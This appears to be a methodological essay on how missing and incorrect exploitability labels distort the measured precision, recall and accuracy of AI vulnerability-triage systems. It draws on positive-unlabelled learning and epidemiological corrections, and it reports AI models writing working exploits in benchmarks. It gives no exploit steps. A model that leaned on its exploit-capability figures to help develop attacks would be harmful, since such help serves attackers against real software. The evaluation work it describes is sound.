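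In one DeepSeek run on CVE-2024-2887, the agent said it could not gain the remaining capabilities. The next summary listed that claim as unproven, and the agent went on to run arbitrary code. The model was the same throughout, so only the instructions and the extra turns account for the different outcome.

Both parts of the method seem to help. When the researchers kept the restarts but let the summaries state as fact that something was impossible, DeepSeek's average fell from 6.7 capabilities to 6.1. The difference is small compared with the variation between bugs, so it is only modest evidence that these statements make agents perform worse. Harder bugs probably cause some of both the pessimism and the failures.

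Human experts make the same kind of mistake. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit for CVE-2023-6702 had privately discussed a more reliable way to exploit the bug and dismissed it as too complex. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview carried out the same plan, although no public description of the technique existed. The new exploit worked almost every time, while the earlier public ones worked only some of the time, so a label of "exploitable, but unreliably" would have needed changing.

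### How negative labels expire

Carlini and colleagues report a test in which models tried to exploit known bugs, in addition to a comparison of 198 severity ratings that required no exploits. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the bugs in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla fixed them in the next version. When Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control of the processor in 29 more attempts. Both models attacked a test program that imitated part of Firefox without the browser's process sandbox.

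The numbers count attempts rather than bugs, so they don't mean that 179 labels changed. In the Firefox test described in Mythos Preview's system card, almost every success relied on the same two bugs. If that also applies here, most of the new model's successes came from exploiting a few bugs repeatedly, while the old model nearly always failed.

In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 bugs and Opus 4.6 on 15. Switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview would therefore change the label on at least 142 bugs from "no" to "yes", even though the software and the bugs were the same.

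Repeating an attempt with the same model does little to keep exploitable bugs from being labelled unexploitable. If a model fails *n* independent attempts on a bug, the approximate 95% upper confidence bound on its chance of success per attempt is 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 failures. That bound applies only to that model with those tools and that time limit, so a stronger model could succeed more often. The attempts may also not be independent, because a model that wrongly treats a step as impossible can make the same mistake every time.

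Unlike negative labels, positive labels don't go out of date, even if the next model can't reproduce the exploit. Replacing Opus 4.6's ExploitGym labels with those of the newer Opus 4.7 would have lost at least eight correct positives. An evaluator should keep every confirmed success and rerun only the failures.

Old negative labels are risky because models are quickly getting better at writing exploits. In March 2026 Anthropic still described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and in April it announced Mythos Preview. In May Cheng and colleagues predicted that models of that level would become widely available within six to 12 months. By November, Kang and colleagues had gotten MiMo, whose weights anyone can download, to demonstrate 67% of ExploitBench's capabilities on the 21 bugs, compared with 91% for Mythos Preview. MiMo had 2,000 turns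 instead of 300, but its runs cost less than $15 each.

The 659 ExploitGym bugs that no model exploited are therefore best described as unexploited as of May 2026. Epoch AI has since written about Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, and a rerun with a stronger model would probably turn some of the 659 into positives. The original runs would still be worth keeping because they show which bugs a capable attacker failed to exploit in two or six hours.

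Mythos Preview found a bug in software that runs virtual machines. The bug lets a program inside a virtual machine write to memory outside it, which makes it easy to crash the host computer. Carlini and colleagues thought the bug might be useful as part of a longer attack, but they reported that Mythos Preview "was not able to produce a functional exploit". Because they did not call the bug unexploitable, their report will stay accurate even if someone later exploits it.

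## How missing and wrong labels distort measured triage accuracy

Calculating precision and accuracy requires a yes or a no for every crash, so evaluators often score unlabelled bugs as "not exploitable". Machine-learning researchers call such data positive-unlabelled, and it is common outside security too. *Assessing Binary Classifiers Using Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Claesen, De Smet and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of health insurance records, which mark some people as diabetic but miss those who are undiagnosed. *Evaluating the Predictive Performance of Positive-Unlabelled Classifiers* (Saunders and Freitas, 2022) reviews 51 articles that propose classifiers for such data and points out that many standard measures cannot be calculated exactly without full labels.

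### A test on 1,000 crashes

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 crashes, of which 300 are truly exploitable under fixed conditions. Only 100 of the 300 have a public exploit, so the labelling rate *c* is one third. An AI system correctly classifies 90% of the exploitable crashes and 90% of the others. It therefore calls 340 crashes exploitable, 270 of them correctly.

The evaluator knows only which crashes have a public exploit. If the AI recognises exploitable crashes equally well with or without a public exploit, it flags 90 of the 100 labelled crashes and 180 of the 200 unlabelled exploitable ones. The evaluator counts those 180 correct answers as false alarms.

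| | Public exploit | No public exploit |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answers "exploitable"** | 90 | 250 (180 right, 70 wrong) |
| **AI answers "not exploitable"** | 10 | 650 (630 right, 20 wrong) |

The false positive rate in the next table is the share of non-exploitable crashes that the AI flags.

| Measure | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 270 of 340 = 79% | 90 of 340 = 26% |
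| Recall | 270 of 300 = 90% | 90 of 100 = 90% |
| False positive rate | 70 of 700 = 10% | 250 of 900 = 28% |
| Accuracy | 900 of 1,000 = 90% | 740 of 1,000 = 74% |

A program that always answers "not exploitable" has a true accuracy of 70% on this set, but its measured accuracy is 90% because 900 crashes have no public exploit. It therefore ranks above the AI, and would even rank above a perfect system, whose measured accuracy would be 80% because the evaluator would mark 200 of its correct answers wrong. Ramola, Jain and Radivojac (2019), in *Estimating classification accuracy in positive-unlabeled learning*, warn that researchers who can't beat such a trivial classifier may wrongly conclude that they have failed to build a good one.

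### Where the errors come from

The number of crashes the AI flags doesn't depend on the labels, but only a share *c* of its correct flags count as correct. This gives the simplest of the bias formulas:

measured precision = *c* × true precision

In the example, one third of 79% is 26%. Measured recall stays at 90% because the AI is as likely to recognise an exploitable crash that is labelled as one that isn't.

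The measured false positive rate is too high because the evaluator calculates it over a mixture. Let *h* be the share of unlabelled crashes that are exploitable, here 200 of 900, or 22%. The AI flags these at its recall and the rest at its true false positive rate:

measured false positive rate = *h* × recall + (1 − *h*) × true false positive rate

With the example's numbers, the measured false positive rate is 0.22 × 0.90 + 0.78 × 0.10, or about 0.28. An AI with better recall therefore appears to raise more false alarms. If one system has a recall of 90% and an actual false positive rate of 8%, and another has 60% and 10%, the first is better on both measures. But on this test set its measured false positive rate would be 26%, compared with 21% for the second.

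For accuracy, each unlabelled exploitable crash reverses the marking, so a right answer loses a point and a wrong one gains it. If *u* is the share of all crashes that are exploitable but unlabelled, here 20%, then:

measured accuracy = true accuracy − *u* × (2 × recall − 1)

This gives 0.90 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.74. When recall is below 50%, the term in brackets is negative, so the missing labels raise the score. The program that always answers "not exploitable" has zero recall and gains the full 20 points.

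Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derive the relation for the false positive rate and a similar one for ranking quality (AUC):

measured AUC = *h*/2 + (1 − *h*) × true AUC

On this test set, a system that ranked every exploitable crash above every harmless one would measure 0.89 instead of 1.

### When easy bugs get exploits first

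The formula for precision assumes that, among exploitable bugs, the chance of being labelled doesn't depend on the AI's verdict. This assumption is often unrealistic, because people tend to publish exploits for easy bugs first, and an AI probably recognises easy bugs more often too. *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* (Kumar and Lambert, 2024) describes the same problem in healthcare, where doctors are more likely to diagnose severe cases, so estimates of how many cases remain undiagnosed are poor.

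Suppose the AI still flags 270 of the 300 exploitable crashes, but these include 99 of the 100 with a public exploit and only 171 of the other 200, or 86%. Its measured recall is then 99%, although its true recall is still 90%. The missing labels now raise its measured recall but still lower its measured precision, which is 29% (99 of the 340 crashes it flags).

The formula for precision needs an extra factor in this case:

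measured precision = *c* × true precision × (recall on labelled bugs / recall on all exploitable bugs)

An evaluator can't calculate the last factor without knowing which unlabelled bugs are exploitable, but ignoring it introduces a new error. Even if the evaluator knew that *c* was one third, multiplying the measured precision by three would give 87%, which is higher than the true 79%.

Labels from AI attempts are likely to have the same bias. A weak model exploits the bugs that suit its abilities, and a triage system built on a similar model may recognise the same ones, so its measured recall may be too high. If most labels come from prize-winning exploits for difficult targets, however, measured recall may be too low for an AI that recognises ordinary exploitable bugs well.

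### Wrong positive labels

Some positive labels are wrong, for example because an exploit on GitHub is fake or a PoC only crashes the target. Suppose 20 of the 700 harmless crashes in the test set have such a label. The set then has 120 positive labels, and 100 of them are right.

The original AI flags 90 of the 100 correctly labelled crashes and, at its usual false positive rate of 10%, two of the other 20. Its measured recall is 92 of 120, or 77%. The AI has lost 13 points mostly for rejecting bugs that it was right to reject. In general, if *b* is the share of positive labels that are right:

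measured recall = *b* × true recall + (1 − *b*) × true false positive rate

Measured precision barely changes. It rises from 26% to 27%, because two of the AI's false alarms now count as correct.

Wrong positive labels mainly affect recall, while missing labels mainly affect precision. An evaluator who accepts weaker evidence of exploitability to fill in missing labels may introduce wrong positive labels instead.

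### Differences by bug type, platform and age

A single labelling rate rarely fits a whole test set, because a source may cover some bug types and platforms better than others. Suppose a source labels 60% of the exploitable Windows bugs and 7% of the exploitable Linux bugs, and the test counts unlabelled bugs as not exploitable. An AI with a true precision of 79% on both platforms would have a measured precision of about 47% on Windows and 6% on Linux.

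Age has a similar effect, because exploits take time to appear. Iannone, Sellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Early and Realistic Exploitability Prediction of Just-Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities*, matched 147,900 CVEs against Exploit-DB. Among the exploited bugs, the first exploit appeared an average of 194 days after disclosure, and after more than 532 days for a tenth of them. Both figures are probably too low, because the team collected its data in November 2021 and could not count later exploits.

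The next table applies the original AI to three groups of bugs. In each group, 30% of the bugs are exploitable, and the AI correctly classifies 90% of the exploitable bugs and 90% of the others. Only the labelling rate differs between groups, and the rates are invented.

| Age of the bugs | Labelling rate | Measured precision | Measured false positive rate | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
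| One month | 5% | 4% | 33% | 67% |
| Six months | 20% | 16% | 30% | 71% |
| Several years | 33% | 26% | 28% | 74% |

The AI seems to do much worse on recent bugs, although its true precision is 79% in all three groups. Language models may have seen old bugs and their exploits during training, so evaluators often compare results from before and after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Missing labels can lower measured precision and accuracy after the cutoff, which an evaluator could easily mistake for evidence that the model had memorised the older answers. A drop in recall would be better evidence of memorisation, because missing labels don't change recall as long as labelling is independent of the AI's verdict.

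Missing labels do not always have the largest effect on measured accuracy, however. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Haddad and colleagues in which language models sometimes did better on vulnerabilities disclosed after the cutoff than on earlier ones. Ullah's team takes this as a sign that the records from the two periods differ in ways other than missing labels.

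In Iannone's study, the conventional classifiers performed best on data from before 2010. Newer bugs may be harder to judge from their descriptions, or Exploit-DB may have covered a smaller share of them. The scores alone can't separate these explanations.

### When rankings survive and when they reverse

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two AI systems is better may not need their true scores. Some measures still rank the systems correctly if both are tested on the same crashes and the labelling is independent of both systems' verdicts.

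The table below compares the original AI with a more cautious one that has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. The F-measure combines precision and recall. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between the AI's verdicts and the labels, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Measure | Original AI, true | Cautious AI, true | Original AI, measured | Cautious AI, measured | Order |
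|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 79% | 96% | 26% | 32% | Kept |
| Recall | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% | Kept |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 80% | 81% | 73% | Kept |
| Matthews correlation | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.35 | Kept |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% | 74% | 83% | Reversed |
| F-measure | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.42 | Reversed |

The original AI's clear lead in F-measure has disappeared, although the reversal is too small to mean much in a test with 100 positive labels. Its lead in accuracy has become a clear deficit. The cautious AI benefits because it flags fewer of the unlabelled exploitable crashes, so the evaluator marks fewer of its correct answers wrong.

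Ramola and colleagues prove that balanced accuracy and the Matthews correlation keep their order. For balanced accuracy, the relation is:

measured balanced accuracy − 50% = (*b* − *h*) × (true balanced accuracy − 50%)

Here *b* is again the share of positive labels that are right, and *h* is the share of unlabelled bugs that are exploitable. Neither depends on the AI, so every system's lead over guessing shrinks by the same factor. In the example, *b* is 1 and *h* is 0.22, so the original AI's lead of 40 points shrinks to 31. The program that always answers "not exploitable" has no lead, so it stays at 50%. The proof covers wrong positive labels too, provided those errors are also independent of the AI's verdict.

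The literature gives conflicting results on whether positives hidden among the unlabelled items can change which of two models has the higher AUC. Claesen and colleagues give an example in which two models have AUCs of 72.5% and 73.2% when every unlabelled item counts as negative. If 10% of the unlabelled items are positive, the AUCs become 75.5% and 74.7%, and the order reverses. But the formula from Jain and colleagues gives 75.0% and 75.8% for the same two models. It adjusts every model's AUC by the same rule and never reverses their order. So if hidden positives rank like the labelled ones, their number alone can't explain the reversal. Claesen and colleagues also find that a model with higher recall than another at every false positive rate remains better whatever the share of hidden positives.

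All of these guarantees fail if labelling depends on something that one AI handles better than the other. Suppose the 300 exploitable crashes are split evenly between Windows and Linux, and 90 of the Windows crashes but only ten of the Linux ones have a public exploit. AI A is better on Windows, AI B is better on Linux, and each raises 70 false alarms.

| | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on Windows | 90% | 80% |
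| Recall on Linux | 60% | 90% |
| True recall overall | 75% | 85% |
| Measured recall overall | 87% | 81% |
| True precision | 76% | 78% |
| Measured precision | 29% | 25% |
| True balanced accuracy | 83% | 88% |
| Measured balanced accuracy | 82% | 77% |

AI B is better overall on all three measures, but AI A appears better because nine-tenths of the labels come from the platform where A does well. Reporting recall separately for each platform would show B's advantage on Linux, though an estimate based on ten labelled crashes would be very imprecise.

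The same reversal can happen with easy and difficult bugs. When a new model correctly flags exploitable bugs that nobody has yet managed to exploit, each one counts as a false alarm. If the model also misses a few easy bugs that an older model catches, it will score worse than the older model. The bias is therefore worst for the systems that improve most on existing knowledge.

### When the AI and the label share errors

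Agreement with a label is good evidence only if the AI and the label source are unlikely to make the same mistakes. For yes-or-no verdicts, the AI matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong. If the AI is wrong on a share *a* of crashes, the label is wrong on a share *l*, and both are wrong on a share *j*, then:

measured accuracy = 1 − *a* − *l* + 2*j*

Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong because the source treats every heap overflow as exploitable. An AI that follows the same rule makes the same mistakes, so *a*, *l* and *j* are all 10% and its measured accuracy is 100%. A better AI is wrong on only 5% of crashes, and its mistakes are independent of the source's. Both are then wrong on 0.5% of crashes, and the better AI's measured accuracy is 86%.

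Shared inputs can have the same effect as shared rules. In the example with 20 wrong positive labels, suppose those labels come from fake exploits on GitHub, which the AI can search. If it treats every fake as real, it flags all 20 crashes instead of two. Its true precision drops from 79% to 75%, but its measured precision rises from 27% to 31% and its measured recall from 77% to 92%.

*POLAR* (Tang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a system that uses language models to rank threats, shows how this could happen. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a bug within 30 days from advisories, KEV entries, Exploit-DB records and public PoCs. The paper compares these estimates with EPSS scores, which are also forecasts and use some of the same evidence. If a fake PoC raised both numbers, the comparison would count the shared mistake as a success. A close match would show that the system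 can reproduce much of what EPSS predicts, which is useful if EPSS is unavailable, but not how often either one is right.

Very high precision on incomplete labels can be a warning sign. If an exploitable bug's chance of being labelled exploitable doesn't depend on the AI's verdict, and the positive labels are right, measured precision can't exceed the share of exploitable bugs that are labelled. Suciu and colleagues report that their classifier had 86% precision at 60% recall, 30 days after disclosure. Either at least 86% of exploitable bugs had a recorded exploit, or the classifier favoured the kinds of bugs for which people publish exploits. The second is quite likely, since the team trained it on records of exploits. That bias suits their aim of predicting whether somebody will develop an exploit, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of whether an exploit is possible.

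### What studies of AI triage use as truth

The review by Ullah and colleagues covers 23 studies published since 2024 on language models that predict, assess or prioritise vulnerabilities. Most take their ground truth from public vulnerability records, including CVSS scores, weakness types, the KEV catalogue and EPSS probabilities. A few build their own datasets from advisories, bug reports or code repositories. The studies differ in how they define labels and separate training data from test data. Labels that record whether attackers will exploit a bug also depend on how long the researchers wait and who maintains the list of exploited bugs.

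The review places four of the 23 under exploitability. Three of these each use a different kind of ground truth, so readers can infer little about the ground truth from the category alone.

*VulStamp* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that many vulnerabilities are hard to exploit. Its system predicts which of four CVSS severity bands a flaw in C or C++ code belongs to, although the review describes it as predicting exploitability. GPT-3.5 first writes a short report on how an attacker could exploit the code, and a second model then chooses a band. All 6,769 vulnerabilities in the dataset have a band, so none appears unlabelled, but the labels contain no evidence from exploits.

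Severity labels can also change over time. The paper mentions CVE-2021-45046, whose CVSS score rose from 3.7 to 9.0 after a reassessment found that it allowed remote code execution. An AI that called it critical on the first day would have been scored as wrong against that day's label.

VulStamp was trained on vulnerabilities disclosed before 18 August 2022 and tested on later ones. An earlier study split the same data at random, so its system could learn from vulnerabilities disclosed after the ones it was tested on. VulStamp's average recall over the four bands was 32%. Four of the models it was compared with scored exactly 25%, the score a program would get by choosing the same band every time.

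Iannone's team used public exploits instead and dealt with unlabelled bugs more carefully. They called a bug without an exploit "neutral" rather than "not exploitable". In each of 22 rounds, they chose a reference date and ignored every exploit that appeared after it. They also dropped bugs disclosed in the 532 days before that date if no exploit had appeared by then, because it was too early to label them.

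This rule removes many doubtful negatives, but it creates another bias. Suppose 1,000 bugs are less than 532 days old and 50 of them already have an exploit. The rule drops the 950 without one and keeps the 50, so every remaining recent bug has a positive label. A system that labeled all of them exploitable would have a measured precision of 100% on this group. Dropping the 50 as well would avoid this bias, but the test would then cover only older bugs.

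Even the way researchers match exploits to bugs can change the labelling rate. Iannone and colleagues found that only 7.9% of CVE records linked to an exploit on Exploit-DB. When they started from the exploits in the same archive and looked up the CVEs named in each entry, the share of CVEs with a matching exploit rose to 16%. An evaluator who followed only the links in the CVE records would have missed about half of the available positive labels. This would have roughly halved the measured precision of any AI whose verdicts were unrelated to which links were missing.

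The study also tested five small pretrained language models based on the 2018 BERT design. They behaved like a program that always answers "neutral", which would be right on 84% of the full dataset because 84% of the bugs had no known exploit. The study included such a program as a baseline and reported the Matthews correlation and F-measure, which don't reward always answering "neutral". These results are weak evidence about today's much more capable models, but an 84% accuracy figure would be just as misleading for a new model.

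The third study, *POLAR* (2025), describes an earlier version of the system that Tang's team later compared with EPSS. An EPSS score has no value for "unknown", so a bug whose exploitation nobody noticed may receive a low probability.

Taken at face value, strong results in these three studies would show that a system can predict an assessor's severity rating in the first, the appearance of a public exploit in the second, and another model's forecast in the third. These are different targets, so an evaluator can't put the scores on one scale or average them. Others could rescore the same verdicts with better labels, but only if they have the original data or a system they can rerun. Ullah and colleagues found public code, data or prompts for only seven of the 23 studies.

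## Building and correcting a labelled test set

Other researchers can rescore an AI system's verdicts only if the test set records how each label was decided. A "no" could mean that somebody proved the bug harmless or that nobody checked. An evaluator can use a label format that distinguishes these cases, then estimate the missing answers from assumptions or by trying to exploit a random sample of the crashes.

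### A label with three values

A useful format labels each crash as shown exploitable, shown not exploitable, or unknown. The label holds only under the conditions recorded beside it. The table applies this format to three cases described earlier.

| | Dolby decoder on a Pixel 9 | The same decoder on a Mac | An ExploitGym bug that no model exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | Shown exploitable | Shown not exploitable | Unknown |
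| **Build** | The phone's | Apple's, with a bounds check | The benchmark's, without sanitizers |
| **Mitigations** | The phone's defaults | The bounds check | Standard ones off |
| **Attacker's access** | Can send an audio message | Can supply an audio file | Can send input to the target |
| **Effect** | Code execution | Anything that needs the out-of-bounds write | Code execution |
| **Evidence** | A working exploit | The check stops the write | Seven models failed |
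| **Effort** | Eight person-weeks | Not applicable | Two hours per model, with six-hour runs by two of them |
| **Date** | 2026 | 2026 | May 2026 |

Software vendors already publish similar labels in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format, where they state whether a known vulnerability affects a product. CISA's *VEX Status Justification Jun22* (2022) lists four statuses: "not affected", "affected", "fixed" and "under investigation". "Affected" is a weaker claim than "shown exploitable", because it doesn't require an exploit. "Under investigation" lets a vendor avoid guessing, much like "unknown".

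### What can justify a "no"

A vendor can give one of five reasons for the status "not affected". These reasons are a good starting list for negative labels, but CISA describes them as assertions, so an evaluator still needs evidence that the reason given is true.

| Reason | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| The component is not in the product | A full list of what the build contains |
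| The faulty code is not in the product | The source files and build settings |
| The product never runs the faulty code | Proof that no attacker input reaches it |
| An attacker cannot control the faulty code | An analysis of every value the attacker can influence, on every path to the fault |
| Built-in mitigations prevent the attack | Proof that they stop the memory error itself |

A fuzzer can find a crash in code that the product never runs. Fuzzers often test a library function through a small program written for that purpose, and the finished product may never pass attacker-controlled data to that function. Ordinary testing can't prove that the code is unreachable, because it tries only some of the possible inputs.

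An attacker's lack of control is harder to establish. SPDX's *VexJustificationType*, part of a standard for describing software components, accepts this justification when an attacker "cannot mount any anticipated attack". This criterion is too weak for ground truth because exploits often use behaviour that nobody anticipated, as Dullien's argument implies. Lacombe and Bardin's overflow, which always copies almost 2⁶⁴ bytes, meets a stricter standard, but only in a single-threaded program, so the label should list that condition. A formal proof also justifies a negative label if the label states the proof's assumptions.

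A crash should stay labelled "unknown" if the only evidence against exploitability is a missing public exploit, a low severity score, an expert's unexplained "no" or a failed exploit attempt. An evaluator should still record this evidence, because it helps others decide which bugs to try to exploit next and how much effort to spend.

Even basic facts in bug records need checking. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *ARVO*, found incorrect data, such as wrong crashes or fixes, in 1,518 of 10,440 records (14.5%) from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. They packaged 6,138 memory-safety bugs so that anyone can rebuild the vulnerable and fixed versions and replay the crash. An evaluator can then rerun an exploit on the fixed version to check that it used the intended bug. But Mei and colleagues found more than 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had wrongly marked as fixed.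 An exploit of the intended bug would still work on one of those "fixed" versions, so the evaluator would wrongly reject it.

### Estimating the labelling rate from the labels

The cheapest correction needs no new exploit attempts. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, show how to estimate the labelling rate *c* without any confirmed negatives. For a triage test, the steps are:

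1. Train a classifier to distinguish labelled crashes from unlabelled ones. Its output *g*(*x*) estimates the probability that a crash with features *x* has a positive label.
2. Average *g*(*x*) over labelled crashes that the classifier did not see in training. This average is the estimate of *c*.
3. Divide the number of labelled crashes by *c* to estimate how many crashes are exploitable.
4. Divide the AI's measured precision by *c*.

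The method works because a crash has a label only if it is exploitable and somebody has labelled it:

*g*(*x*) = *c* × probability that the crash is exploitable

If the features make it certain that a crash is exploitable, *g*(*x*) equals *c*. In the earlier test of 1,000 crashes, 100 of the 300 exploitable ones had a public exploit. An ideal classifier would output one third for each of those 100, so the evaluator would correctly estimate that 300 crashes were exploitable and that the AI's precision was 79%, not the measured 26%. In a simulation by Elkan and Noto where the true *c* was 0.20, the method estimated *c* as 0.193 from only 20 labelled examples.

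The method assumes that every exploitable bug is equally likely to get a label, and exploit data violate this assumption. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes a common pattern in which positive cases that resemble negative ones are less likely to be labelled. Suppose that 150 of the 300 exploitable crashes are easy to exploit and 150 are hard, and that 90 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones have a public exploit. A good classifier would output 0.60 for the easy crashes and 0.07 for the hard ones. The average over the labelled crashes would be 0.55, because most of them are easy. The evaluator would then estimate 183 exploitable crashes instead of 300, and a precision of 48% instead of 79%.

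The calculation also assumes that the features determine whether a labelled crash is exploitable, but a sanitizer report rarely does. If the labelled crashes looked only 70% likely to be exploitable on average, the estimate of *c* would fall to 0.23 even if labelling were random, and the estimated precision would be an impossible 113%. This error and the one from non-random labelling push in opposite directions, so a plausible result may only mean that they cancelled out.

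Fake exploits also cause a problem because they can lead to a crash being labelled exploitable when it isn't. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) states that positive-unlabeled learning methods assume no negative case is labelled.

More flexible methods replace *c* with a separate labelling probability for each case. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) found that allowing for biased labelling improved classifiers even when the labelling process was unknown. But Bekker and Davis note that an unknown labelling process requires extra assumptions. For exploits, the labelling probability depends on who wanted to attack the software and whether they published the exploit, and datasets rarely record either.

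### Correcting for known error rates

If an evaluator knows how often a label source is wrong, a formula from epidemiology gives the true share of exploitable crashes. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity here is the share of exploitable bugs that the source labels exploitable, which is *c*. Specificity is the share of harmless bugs that it does not label exploitable.

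In the version of the test where 20 of the 700 harmless crashes have a fake exploit, 120 of the 1,000 crashes have a positive label. The labels have a sensitivity of one third and a specificity of 680 of 700, or 97.1%. The formula gives a true share of 30%, which is correct. It also gives the AI's precision when applied only to the 340 crashes that the AI flagged. Of those, 92 (27.1%) have a positive label, and the formula again gives a precision of 79%.

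The estimated precision depends heavily on the assumed labelling rate, *c*. It would be 51% if *c* were 50% instead of 33%, and an impossible 109% if *c* were 25%. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, advise discarding error rates that produce impossible results. Here that rules out any *c* below about 27%, but still leaves a wide range of possible values for *c*.

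Edwards and colleagues also warn that the error rates measured in one sample must apply to the sample being corrected. That is doubtful for kernelCTF and syzbot bugs. Small validation samples add uncertainty. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate was 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people.

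### Combining several imperfect sources

Latent class models estimate the label sources' error rates and the true answers together. They treat exploitability as a hidden class that influences the labels from each source. The Dawid–Skene model for expert ratings is one example.

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, show that two tests are enough to estimate error rates if an evaluator applies both to two groups with different shares of positive cases. Each group has four possible combinations of results, whose shares add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers. The resulting six numbers match the six unknowns, which are the false positive and false negative rates of each test and the true share of positives in each group.

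One paper applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium study. It estimated that one test missed 3.4% of infections and the other 3.1%. A separate study of 362 patients with confirmed tuberculosis found rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

The method requires each test to have the same error rates in both groups, but exploit sources often don't, because their coverage varies by platform. The tests' errors must also be independent. Hui and Walter consider independence a reasonable assumption for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Public exploits and AI attempts are much less independent, since both tend to succeed on easy bugs.

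Suppose two sources each label 100 of the 300 exploitable crashes, with no false positives, and both favour the easy crashes as in the earlier example. Both would label about 55 of the same crashes. The model assumes the sources are independent, so it would estimate that each finds 55% of all exploitable crashes and that there are about 180 in total. This is too low because the shared preference for easy crashes increases the overlap, which makes both sources look more thorough than they are.

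Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, found a similar failure in real data. They applied a model to three hearing tests taken by 666 people whose true condition was known from a better test. The model estimated that 54% had impaired hearing, but the true figure was 42%. Its results suggested classifying people as impaired if at least two tests were positive, which would have misclassified 42% of the people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing. With only three tests, one can't check from the data whether the errors are independent.

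### Auditing a random sample

All these corrections rely on assumptions about untested bugs. An audit tests some of those bugs. The statistical methods come from medicine, where often only some patients get a definitive test.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example of 500 people scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five of those have cancer. Among people who have a biopsy, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if the cancer rates found by biopsy hold for everyone in each group, about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer, as do about 50 of the 400 with normal scans. The scan then detects only about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

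Begg and Greenes proposed this correction in 1983. It scales up the results separately for each group. It assumes that the decision to check a case depends only on recorded information, such as the scan result, and not directly on the true answer. Existing exploit attempts violate this assumption because researchers choose bugs that look promising for reasons that a dataset doesn't record. An evaluator can satisfy the assumption by choosing at random which crashes to check.

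In the test of 1,000 crashes, the AI flagged 90 crashes with a public exploit and 250 without one. The evaluator draws 50 of the 250 at random and has somebody try to exploit them. If 36 attempts succeed, the calculation is:

- estimated exploitable crashes among the 250: 250 × 36/50 = 180
- estimated precision: (90 + 180) / 340 = 79%

The sample gives a share of 72%, with a standard error of √(0.72 × 0.28 / 50 × 200/249), or about 0.057. The factor 200/249 corrects for the sample covering a fifth of the 250 crashes. The 95% margin of error is about 28 crashes, which changes precision by eight percentage points, so the interval for precision runs from 71% to 88%. Auditing 125 crashes instead of 50 would halve the margin. At the average cost of a GPT-5.5 attempt in ExploitGym, 50 attempts would cost about $1,700.

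This estimate matches the true precision only because every attempt on an exploitable crash succeeded. An attacker who exploited only half of them would have about 18 successes, which would lower the estimated precision to 53%. Because an attempt can fail on an exploitable crash, the audit gives a lower bound on precision, apart from sampling error. Evidence that some crashes are not exploitable can provide an upper bound. If five of the 14 failures involved code that the attacker could not reach, at most 45 of the 50 crashes would be exploitable and the estimated precision could not exceed 93%.

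An evaluator can measure the attacker's strength by secretly mixing in crashes with known exploits. If the weaker attacker succeeds on 75% of these, dividing the 18 successes by 0.75 gives 24, which raises the estimated precision from 53% to 62%. This is still below 79%, because bugs with known exploits tend to be easier to exploit.

Recall is harder to audit. The AI rejected 650 crashes that have no public exploit. Only 20 of them are exploitable, so a random sample of 50 would miss all 20 about one time in five. The next table assumes that the audit of flagged crashes gave the correct total of 270.

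| Exploits found among 50 rejected crashes | Estimated exploitable crashes among the 650 | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96% |
| 1 | 13 | 92% |
| 2 | 26 | 88% |
| 3 | 39 | 85% |

The true recall is 90%. Cronin and Vickers found even larger jumps in their cancer example, where finding one missed cancer instead of two raised the estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%. An audit that skips the rejected crashes is worse because it provides no information about what the AI missed. For this reason, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) recommend checking a random share of the negative results in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. If the AI gives probabilities, the evaluator can check more of the crashes the AI narrowly rejected, then weight each result to account for its higher chance of selection.

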